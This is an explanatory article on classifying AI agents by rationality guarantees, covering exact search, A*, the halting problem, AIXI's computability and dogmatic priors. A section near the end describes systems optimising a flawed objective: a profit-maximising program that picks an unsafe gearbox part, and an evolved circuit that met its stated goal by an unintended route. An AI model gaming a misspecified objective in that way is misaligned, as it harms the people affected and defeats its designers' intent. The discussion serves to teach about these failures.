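# Classifying AI agents by their rationality guarantees: always-optimal, eventually-optimal and most-probably-correct designs

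## What a rationality guarantee says about an agent

In artificial intelligence, a rationality guarantee is a provable statement about how good an agent's choices are for stated problems, time limits and assumptions. An agent is any system that takes in information and acts on it, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or software that plans delivery routes. Some designs come with a proof that they pick the best available action every time. For others, the proof covers only their choices after unlimited computing or experience. Many systems that learn from data aim for the answer most likely to be right, often with no proof. A guarantee doesn't measure ability, since a very capable program may have none while a weak one has a strong proof about a tiny problem.

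### Agents, programs and machines

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines the basic terms. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a percept from its sensors and produces an action, which may be no action at all if it is still computing. The agent function is an abstract rule, something like an endless table, that pairs every possible history of percepts with an action. Engineers write the agent program, the code that turns percepts into actions, and it runs on a machine that can execute only a limited number of instructions per step. The environment consists of a set of states, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for how much of the state reaches the sensors.

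The difference between function and program matters because of time. A function is computable if some program eventually produces the right output. Russell and Subramanian call it feasible on a given machine only if a program produces that output when it is due, so far fewer functions are feasible than computable. In their example of chess under tournament rules, a personal computer could run a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then makes the best move. The program would lose on time because its search continues regardless of the clock.

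### Rational choices and lucky ones

Judging one choice better than another requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In Russell and Subramanian's treatment, this function is external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program may or may not contain a copy of it. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure is expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists commonly take the rational act to be the one that maximises this average, as Lopez-Wild does in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*.

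Suppose a van driver can take the motorway, which takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes when there is a jam, or a back road that always takes 40. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway is the rational choice because its expected time is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes. When there is a jam, the driver loses 50 minutes compared with the back road. The choice was still rational, and a colleague who took the back road that morning on a whim was lucky.

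*Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, calls a decision "right" if its actual outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and "rational" if the decision maker does what she has most reason to do at the time. *Agent Types* includes an exercise on the false claim that a perfectly rational poker player never loses. Such a player can lose because the best play on the visible cards can run into a better hidden hand.

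A rationality guarantee therefore covers the agent's choice but not the outcome, and it need not cover the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Russell and Subramanian note that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the agent takes the expectation according to its own beliefs. An agent that badly misjudges the probability of the jam can choose perfectly given its estimate and still arrive late most mornings.

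### Three classes of design

An always-optimal design returns the best choice, according to its own model and objective, every time it must act. If the model is wrong, or the objective leaves out something the owner cares about, the design can meet this guarantee and still produce poor results.

An eventually-optimal design makes choices that reach or approach the best one as computing time or experience grows without limit. A route planner with a complete map needs only computing time, but a robot in an unfamiliar building needs experience. It can get that experience only by acting, so its early mistakes may do damage.

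A most-probably-correct design returns the answer with the highest estimated probability of being right. Some of these designs have a proven bound. The best-known kind is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which states that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Others have only good test results, so the class includes designs that, strictly speaking, have no rationality guarantee.

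Choosing the answer most likely to be right is also different from maximising expected utility. If the motorway takes 150 minutes in a jam instead of 90, it is still the faster road nine days out of ten, so a design that picks the answer most likely to be right will choose it. But the motorway's expected travel time has risen to 42 minutes, so a design that maximises expected utility will take the back road.

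### A round trip through 20 cities

The travelling salesman problem can illustrate all three classes. An agent knows all the distances between 20 cities and must find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns to the start. Nothing is uncertain, so the best choice is the shortest route.

Exhaustive search measures every tour and keeps the shortest. With the starting city fixed, the other 19 cities can follow in 19! orders, but this counts each loop twice, once in each direction. That leaves 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16 tours. A computer that measures a billion tours a second needs roughly two years to check them all. The result is certain to be the shortest tour, so the design is always-optimal if the user can wait that long.

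Local search with random restarts begins with a random tour and tries small changes, such as cutting two links and reconnecting the pieces the other way round. It keeps any change that shortens the tour and stops when none does. The resulting tour may still be longer than the best one, so the program starts again from a new random tour, keeping the shortest tour found so far.

Each restart has a nonzero probability *p* of finding the best tour, because the randomly drawn starting tour might itself be the best one. The chance that *k* independent restarts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the design is eventually-optimal.

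However, the proof gives no useful estimate of when the search will succeed. It guarantees only that *p* is at least the chance of a direct hit, about 1 in 6 × 10^16, and at that value the method would be no faster than exhaustive search. In practice *p* is usually far larger, but this is an observation about typical maps, not part of the proof. The user also gets no signal that the search has succeeded. Neumaier's *Complete search for constrained global optimization* lists repeated random starts among the "asymptotically complete" methods, which have "no means to know when a global minimizer has been found".

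A trained predictor is a most-probably-correct design. Engineers train a neural network on many maps for which they already have good tours. Given a new map, the network immediately outputs the tour it rates most likely to be the best. Running it again produces the same tour unless engineers add search or randomness. If the new map resembles the training maps, the tour will probably be short, but the procedure doesn't check whether a shorter one exists, and it has no proven bound unless someone proves one separately.

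Exhaustive search would take two years, but other exact methods are much faster. Michael Held and Richard Karp published one in 1962. It relies on the fact that if part of a shortest tour covers a certain group of cities and ends in Lyon, that part must be the shortest way to cover those cities and end there. The program therefore works out the shortest stretch for every group of cities and every finishing point, starting with small groups and using those results for larger ones. For 20 cities, this takes about 5 million stored results and 45 million elementary steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage in about a second or less.

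Exhaustive search and Held–Karp belong to the same class because both return the shortest tour and prove that it is the shortest. The class describes an agent's design, but the running time of the algorithm that implements it determines where the guarantee is useful. For a driver who leaves in an hour, Held–Karp finds an optimal route in time, while exhaustive search would take two years.

### The five parts of a guarantee

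"This agent chooses optimally" is thus an unfinished sentence. A full guarantee fixes the standard of "best", the set of problems covered, the time or data allowed, the probability of success, and the assumptions behind the proof. For the route planners the entries look like this:

| | Exact search | Local search with random restarts | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of "best" | The shortest tour | The shortest tour | A short tour, judged against solved examples |
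| Problems covered | Any 20-city map with known distances | Any 20-city map with known distances | Maps like those in the training set |
| Time or data allowed | Two years (exhaustive) or about a second (Held–Karp) | Unlimited restarts | A fraction of a second, after training |
| Probability of success | 1 | Approaches 1 | An estimate from tests |
| Assumptions | Correct distances, exact arithmetic | The same, and every tour can come up as a starting point | New maps come from the same source as the training maps |

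A rationality guarantee can allow for some error. Neumaier calls an optimisation method complete if, after a finite time, it establishes that it has found an approximate optimum to within prescribed tolerances. To know what "optimal" means in a description of such software, a user needs to know how wide the tolerance is.

Widening the set of problems an agent must handle can make a guarantee impossible to meet. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes a learning agent that, for any finite class of environments, eventually acts optimally at every time step. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of eventual optimality and proves that no agent can satisfy the strong version across all computable environments.

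Delay can make an agent's solution less valuable even when there is time left to compute. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example of an agent whose solution improves as it computes, while a penalty grows in proportion to the delay. The agent does best to compute for about 2.5 time units and then act. After 4.3 units, the result, net of the penalty, is worse than the guess it could have made at the start. A guarantee about what an agent achieves with unlimited time doesn't specify when it should stop computing and act.

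Probabilities of success can also range over different things. With random restarts, the probability comes from the program's own random draws, and it approaches 1 on every map. The predictor's success rate is an average over maps, so a predictor with a 97 per cent rate could still always fail on one particular kind of map. A customer whose cities happen to form that kind of map could not rely on the average.

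The assumptions behind a guarantee are the easiest part to overlook, and some concern low-level details of the implementation. The proof for random restarts assumes a source of randomness that can produce any tour. A random-number generator with only 32 bits of internal state can produce at most about 4.3 billion different starting tours before it repeats itself, a tiny fraction of the 6 × 10^16 possible tours. If none of those starts leads to the best tour, the search will never find it, however long it runs.

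Exact arithmetic is an assumption of the same sort, and Neumaier shows that it can fail in respected software. His example is a small optimisation problem with 20 whole-number unknowns and an easily checked solution, in which the values alternate between 1 and 2. In 2002 the commercial solver CPLEX 8.0 reported that no solution existed. Of six other solvers he tried, only FortMP solved the problem correctly. CPLEX found the solution after he added a constraint that the solution already satisfied. The failure came from rounding errors, which the problem's structure magnified. Neumaier reserves the label "rigorous" for complete methods that also fully control rounding error.

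### Russell's four notions of rationality

The three classes draw together several literatures that developed largely separately, and they do not appear to come from one founding text. One related scheme is Neumaier's grading of optimisation methods, from incomplete through asymptotically complete to complete and rigorous. The idea of optimality in the limit of experience comes from the theory of learning agents, and the PAC guarantee comes from statistical learning theory. *Delegative Decision Theory*, a sequence of posts on LessWrong, addresses the related practical question of what sorts of software people should delegate their decisions to. It includes the post "A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both".

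The closest thing to an established classification is Stuart Russell's, which distinguishes perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. It only partly overlaps with the three classes.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. Always-optimal designs come closest to this, but perfect rationality is much more demanding because it leaves no time for computing. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments. An always-optimal design needs its best choice ready only when it must act, so such designs do exist for problems small enough to solve before the deadline. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman proposed in 1987 to limit the complexity of the environment until an agent that has to compute its choices does as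 well as one that chooses instantly. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against the idea in 1991.

An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began deliberating. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Exhaustive search may also finish too late for a driver who leaves in an hour, though by a smaller margin. Calculative rationality overlaps with eventual optimality only for agents that improve by computing longer, not for those that improve through experience. It also requires a finished answer, whereas random restarts produce a series of improving candidates with no indication of which is final.

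None of the three classes corresponds to metalevel rationality, in which the agent finds the best combination of computation and action. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1971 as the maximisation of expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". When planning the 20-city tour, such an agent would stop at a route it expected it could improve if the likely saving were worth less than the wait. Poole and Mackworth's agent would have to work out that it should stop at 2.5 time units, and stop then. This is difficult because reasoning about what to compute itself takes time and, as Russell and Subramanian note, is often harder than the original problem.

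Bounded optimality is a standard for an agent's program rather than for its individual choices. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and that one of them, or a small group of equivalents, does better than all the others in the environments the machine is meant for. That program is the bounded-optimal one, and it may belong to any of the three classes. For planning 20-city tours on a laptop, it might be an exact method if there is a minute for each map, or a trained predictor if there are only a few thousandths of a second.

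None of Russell's four notions corresponds specifically to most-probably-correct designs. In the decision-theoretic form used here, all four measure success by utility, so the probability of being right matters only through its effect on utility. A predictor satisfies one of them only if its most likely answer also has the highest expected utility, or if no other program that fits on the machine would do better.

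## Always-optimal designs: how exact choice works and where it stops

An always-optimal design needs an algorithm that finds the best action before the deadline, and a proof that no other action is better. Standard algorithms meet both requirements for small, completely described problems. As problems grow, these algorithms take too long, and some problems cannot be solved with any amount of computing.

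### Working backwards through a decision tree

The owner of a small garage has a used van with a faulty gearbox. A dealer offers her £3,000 for it as it stands. She could instead repair it and sell it for £6,000. The repair costs £1,000 if the fault is minor, which has a probability of 0.6, and £4,500 if it is major. She could also pay £200 for an inspection that shows whether the fault is minor or major before deciding whether to repair the van. With the inspection report, the unrepaired van would sell for £3,500 if the fault is minor and £2,250 if it is major.

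Backward induction starts with the last decisions. After a report of a minor fault, repairing leaves her with £5,000 and selling with £3,500, so she should repair. After a report of a major fault, repairing leaves £1,500 and selling £2,250, so she should sell. Inspecting first is therefore worth 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 2,250 = £3,900 on average, or £3,700 after the fee. Repairing without an inspection is worth 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 1,500 = £3,600 on average, and the dealer's offer is worth £3,000. The best plan is to pay for the inspection and repair the van only if the fault is minor.

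The proof that this plan is optimal also works backwards. At a last decision, the procedure compares all the options directly, so it finds the best one. At any earlier decision, we can assume that it has already found the true best value of every situation that can follow. A plan from this point consists of an action and a continuation after each possible result. Replacing a continuation with the best one can't lower the plan's average value, because an average never falls when one of its parts rises. So at least one optimal plan consists of an action followed by the best continuations, and the procedure compares all plans of this kind. The same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the start. Held and Karp's method for the round trip uses the same principle.

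Backward induction takes far less computation than checking every plan because it makes only one comparison per decision point. A tree with ten decisions in a row, two actions at each, and two possible results of each action has about 350,000 decision points. It has about 10^308 complete plans, since a plan has to specify what to do after every result.

### A* search and the estimate that must not be too high

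Backward induction evaluates every branch, including the hopeless ones. A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the shortest route through a network, and it can leave many branches unexamined without losing the guarantee. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). The algorithm scores each place by adding the distance travelled to reach it to an estimate of the distance remaining, and always continues from the place with the lowest score. The estimate, or heuristic, must never exceed the actual distance remaining. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road is shorter than a straight line.

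Suppose a driver wants the shortest route to a depot. Roads lead from the start to Ashby (40 km) and Barton (30 km). The depot is 50 km by road from Ashby. From Barton, it is 80 km by the direct road, or 20 km to Corley and another 45 km from there. The straight-line distances to the depot are 45 km from Ashby, 58 km from Barton and 42 km from Corley.

| Step | Place examined | Lowest scores now waiting |
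|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Ashby 40 + 45 = 85; Barton 30 + 58 = 88 |
| 2 | Ashby | Barton 88; depot via Ashby 90 |
| 3 | Barton | Depot via Ashby 90; Corley 50 + 42 = 92 |
| 4 | Depot | The search stops with a route of 90 km |

The search finds the 90 km route at its second step but can't stop yet, because Barton's score of 88 means a route through Barton could be as short as 88 km. It stops when the depot has the lowest score. It never explores the road out of Corley, since any route through Corley must be at least 92 km long.

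A* always returns the shortest route. If it were about to return a longer one, some place on the shortest route would still be waiting to be examined, or the search would already have followed that route to its end. The search would have reached the first such place by the shortest way, and the estimate for the rest is no higher than the true remaining distance. The place's score would therefore be no higher than the length of the shortest route, and so lower than the score of the route A* was about to return. But A* always takes the lowest score first, so it would have examined this place before stopping.

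The 1972 *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* restates the theorem that A* finds a minimal-cost path whenever any path exists, provided the heuristic is a lower bound on the true cost. It calls an algorithm with this guarantee "admissible" and keeps the word "optimal" for a separate result about the amount of searching.

An estimate of zero for every place also satisfies the condition, and the search still returns an equally short route, but after more work. If an estimate is too high, the proof no longer holds. For example, if the driver's map wrongly put Ashby 60 km from the depot, Ashby's score would be 100, and A* would return the 95 km route through Barton and Corley without examining Ashby.

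### Time and size

Both proofs assume that the problem stays the same while the computer works. If the dealer withdraws his offer or the road from Ashby closes in the meantime, the answer is optimal for a situation that no longer exists. An agent can avoid some of the delay by computing in advance. Backward induction finds the best action at every decision point, so the agent could store these actions and look them up. That works for the van, but chess has far more positions than any computer can store.

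Deliberation can also change the problem itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) mention an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. To choose exactly, it would need a model of its own hardware, which they think is plausible, though they say it is not yet obvious how to build one. Faster computers help only up to a point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that an experiment must run in real time when no simulation of it is precise enough. Its examples include experiments on the weather, living organisms and economies.

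Even in a static world, the tree may be too large to search. An agent with four possible actions and ten possible percepts faces 40 combinations per step, and 40^10, or about 10^16, over ten steps. A computer that handles a billion combinations a second needs about four months to check them all. Planning 11 steps ahead takes 13 years, and planning 12 steps ahead takes more than 500 years.

Some problems have structure that avoids this growth. In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the full state of its environment, and the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent can therefore treat all histories that lead to the same state alike. Exact planning time grows polynomially with the number of states, which is manageable if there are few. But an environment described by 30 on/off switches has about a billion states.

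Partial observation makes planning much harder. A robot that can't see behind a door has to plan for every state the next room might be in, and for what it might learn on the way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises the earlier results. Deciding whether any policy (a rule for choosing actions) beats a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time. The result holds even when the agent's actions only gather information, without changing the hidden state. With an unlimited planning horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no program solves every case.

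These are mostly worst-case results. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case requires. A route planner may never receive a map on which it fails, but its designer still can't call it always-optimal unless the guarantee is limited to a class of maps that excludes the hard cases.

### Paying an agent to solve the halting problem

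No amount of extra time makes an undecidable problem solvable. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Suppose an agent receives a program and its input, must answer YES or NO, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Exactly one answer is correct for each program and input, so a best action always exists. But an agent that always took the best action would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

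No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose a program H could. An engineer could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers YES and stops if H answers NO. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist. An agent program that was always optimal at this game could serve as H, so it can't exist either.

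The argument rules out an agent that succeeds on all programs. For any single program, either the trivial agent that always answers YES or the one that always answers NO is optimal. A time limit also removes the difficulty, because the agent can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what an agent knows. A program's text settles whether it stops, so an agent that knows the text cannot consider it 70 per cent likely that the program stops. Even if a rational agent only had to do well by its own beliefs, it would still have to determine whether the program stops. Dropping the theory's requirement makes the agent computable, but its guarantee is then only as good as its estimates. Such an agent picks the answer it considers likelier to be right, for example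 YES when it thinks stopping is 70 per cent likely, so it is a most-probably-correct design.

### Problems with no best option

In the halting game, a best answer exists but no program can reliably find it. *The Number Choosing Game*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game with no best answer. The player names any finite number and receives that much utility. No choice is optimal, because the next number up would always have been better. The post assumes that naming a long number carries no penalty, because in real life the time it takes would eventually outweigh the gain and a best number would exist.

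The problem also arises when utility is limited. In a second version, the player must name a number below 100. Naming 99.9 is better than naming 99, and 99.99 is better still, but 100 itself is not allowed. In another variant, the player starts with 100 units and may flip a coin as often as she likes. Heads triples her holding and tails wipes it out. Each planned flip multiplies the expected holding by 1.5, so planning one more always looks better, but a player who never stops gets nothing. After ten flips, the expected holding is about 5,770, although the chance of having anything left is 1 in 1,024.

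One commenter compared the game to linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Linear programming software either finds an optimum or reports that no solution satisfies the constraints or that the objective has no upper limit. The commenter argued that a rational agent should likewise mark the problem as unsolvable and move on. The author replied that the player still has to name a number. Both have a point, since such a report is a valid result for a solver but doesn't give an agent an action to take.

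A guarantee with a tolerance handles the version capped at 100. If the player accepts anything within 0.1 of the limit, 99.9 is good enough. In the unlimited version, every choice falls short by an unlimited amount, so no tolerance helps. To avoid such cases, theorists usually restrict the problem. Leike and Hutter, for example, assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount that makes the total weight of all future rewards finite. Under these conditions, an optimal policy always exists.

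### AIXI: exact choice by definition

The garage owner knew her tree and its probabilities. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that starts with no such knowledge. It assumes only that some program could compute how its environment responds. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing an action at time t, which in slightly simplified notation is:

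aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions a as input and outputs observations o and rewards r.
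- The condition on q keeps only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the possible future under consideration. A program that got the past wrong drops out.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from now to m steps ahead.
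- Each Σ(or) adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each max picks the best action at that point. Together they carry out backward induction on the tree of all possible futures.
- The argmax at the front returns the action with which the best plan begins.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One button gives a reward of 0.5 under either program. The other gives 1 if the shorter program is true and 0 if the longer one is. The second button has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent presses it.

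AIXI is thus always-optimal by definition, since the formula defines its action as the one with the highest expected reward under this prior (the weights an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence). Genewein and colleagues note that no agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments when the average is weighted by this prior, but that AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every individual environment.

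Veness and colleagues adapt a proof by Hutter to show that the total expected squared error of the agent's predictions over its lifetime is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. If that description is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 69. The bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

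No program computes AIXI's choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this with an argument like the one about H and D. Suppose a program did compute them. Then some computable environment runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives reward 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI's prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it gives this one some weight w > 0. As AIXI acts in this environment, it gets no reward and learns to expect none, so the value it assigns to its own policy eventually falls below w. But departing would bring reward 1 if this is the true environment, and no evidence has counted against that, so departing is worth at least w. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

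Leike and Hutter also show that finding an optimal policy is Π⁰₂-hard in semicomputable environments, where a program can produce ever better lower estimates of the probabilities without showing how close they are. Π⁰₂ is a level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by their layers of "there is" and "for every". Whether a program stops is a question with one layer (there is a step at which it has stopped). Whether it stops on every input has two layers (for every input, there is such a step) and belongs to Π⁰₂. Even a machine that could look up the answer to any halting problem couldn't always answer this second question. A general method for finding optimal policies would have to be powerful enough to answer every question in Π⁰₂.

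Finding a near-optimal policy, one whose value is always within some ε of the best, is easier than finding an optimal one but still undecidable. The agent can compute a near-optimal choice if it knows the true environment and the environment's probabilities are computable and add up to 1. If each reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before, rewards beyond the next 44 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so the agent can ignore them and use finite backward induction. AIXI can't do this because its prior mixes all the semicomputable environments, and the mixture isn't computable.

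Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though without any sign that they have settled. AIXI in its original form is not limit computable, for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. If two actions differ in value, increasingly accurate approximations will eventually separate them. If their values are equal, the approximations never separate them, and no finite amount of computing can prove that they won't do so later. Accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best solves this problem, because the agent can then choose either one.

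The other reason is how Hutter's 2005 book defines value over an unlimited future. In a semicomputable environment, the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1, and the missing part can be read as the chance that the environment ends. The book's definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the book's definition chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter replace that definition with a recursive one that counts every reward received. With both changes, a near-optimal version of AIXI with an unlimited horizon is limit computable, and ε can shrink towards zero over time.

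Later work extends these results beyond reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that near-optimal versions of information-seeking agents are also limit computable for finite horizons. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy still exists.

### Dogmatic priors

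The formula for AIXI doesn't specify which universal machine U to use, and program lengths depend on U. In the example with two buttons, a different machine might need 12 bits for the first program and 10 for the second. The two probabilities would then swap, the second button would be worth only 0.2, and the agent would press the first.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds only a limited number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such result holds for AIXI. A predictor sees what happens next regardless of its prediction, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior keeps it from trying something, it may never find out that the prior was wrong.

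Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. It uses an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2. It still counts as universal because every computable environment has positive weight.

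While the agent follows the policy, the two components predict the same percepts, so the probability of the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from the policy has value 0 if that environment is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent puts the probability of hell at about 99 per cent, so it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from departing from its policy. It will therefore stay with a policy worth 0.02 even if another would get 1. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy scores one third, less than the one half it would get by guessing randomly. In both examples, the agent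 exactly maximises expected reward under its own prior.

Other standards of optimality don't solve this problem. The Legg–Hutter intelligence measure is an agent's average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. If the measure uses an ordinary prior and AIXI uses a dogmatic one, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a suitable prior in the measure, a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals.

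Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but it is hard to define a natural machine. One could require short programs for translating between the machine and a reference machine. But with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary one, and translation the other way is also short if the policy is simple. One would also still have to choose a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. They attribute this dependence on the machine to too little exploration, a problem that agents that learn from experience have to deal with in any case.

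### Exact optimisation of the wrong thing

Every always-optimal design optimises exactly for the model, prior and objective it is given, including any errors in them. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of this weakness.

The garage owner's plan depends on her estimate that 60 per cent of such faults are minor. If the true figure is 30 per cent, the inspection plan brings in £2,875 on average, and she should have taken the dealer's £3,000. She could discover this only from evidence outside the tree, such as the garage's repair records, because the calculation itself is correct.

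An error in the objective can do more harm. Suppose the owner hands the decision to a program that maximises her profit, and a supplier offers a cheap part that saves £300 per repair but makes the gearbox likely to fail on the motorway. With a minor fault, the sound repair brings in £5,000 and the cheap one £5,300. The program chooses the cheap part every time because its objective doesn't include buyers' safety. A less exact program might sometimes choose the sound part. More computing power would only make the program better at finding such savings.

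Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. In a simulation, it would have done so. On real hardware, the algorithm used the circuit tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A genetic algorithm is not an exact optimiser, but this one searched well enough to find a solution that met the stated objective without meeting the intended one. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to show why tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system that may meet situations its programmers never imagined.

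AIXI's original definition of value has the same kind of flaw. The agent that gives up a reward of 1 for a tiny one is maximising value as defined, but that value differs from expected reward.

### What an unattainable ideal is good for

Defining an ideal agent can be useful even if no computer can run it. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a procedure for identifying the best decision in every problem could not be run, but they argue that it would still show a full understanding of the problem. They also argue that someone who can't state what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. A definition also makes it possible to measure how far a practical design falls short of the ideal, just as measuring a fast route planner's error requires a definition of the shortest route.

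This defence requires a precise ideal, and they show that the usual recipe of listing the actions, computing the expected utility of each and choosing the highest is incomplete. The garage owner's decision tree already specified the possible actions and their outcomes. But an agent that is itself a deterministic program will in fact take only one action, so someone has to define what would happen if it took another.

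Their example is a game between two identical programs that can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a program treats the other's choice as fixed, with probability p of cooperation, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1. But identical programs always choose alike, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational. Exact calculation can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities to put in the tree.

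Veness and colleagues used AIXI as a guide for building a practical agent, replacing AIXI's two impossible parts with feasible ones. The agent samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than working through the whole tree of futures. It also uses a restricted class of prediction models that it can update quickly, in place of all programs. They call it the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI and report encouraging results on a range of test problems with chance and hidden information.

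*From AGI to ASI* (2026), whose authors include the AIXI proponents Hutter and Legg, calls AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence, but concedes that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide a recipe for building an engine. It also suggests that training a large model to predict internet-scale data is a limited approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, and that adding explicit planning would bring such a system closer to AIXI. The paper describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

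They write that theorists often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, because translating between machines adds only a constant, but that the choice may matter in practice. The dogmatic prior gives a stronger reason for concern. The constant limits a predictor's errors, but not the reward an agent loses by never trying the better action.

Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world or reason correctly about a second agent of its own kind. AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a theory in which the agent's hypotheses can include universal agents like itself. The paper doesn't address the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy.

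## Eventually optimal by computing longer

When an exact method takes too long, a designer can still require the best answer but drop the deadline. "Eventually optimal" can mean three things. A calculatively rational program stops after a finite time and returns the exact answer. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready early and improves it, in the best case until it is optimal. A limit-computable procedure produces guesses that settle on the right answer, but it never signals that they have settled.

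### Calculative rationality

Calculative rationality requires a program to return, for every problem it covers, the choice that was best when the problem arrived. The program must finish in finite time, but there is no limit on how long it may take. Russell and Subramanian give two examples from the AI of their day: programs that evaluate influence diagrams (a compact form of decision tree) and planners that derive a series of steps to a goal from a logical description of the world.

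Their chess program "may take 10^50 times too long" to choose the right move. If a player has three minutes for a move, that comes to about 6 × 10^44 years. Even if computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take 166 doublings, or about 330 years, before the program could choose the move in time.

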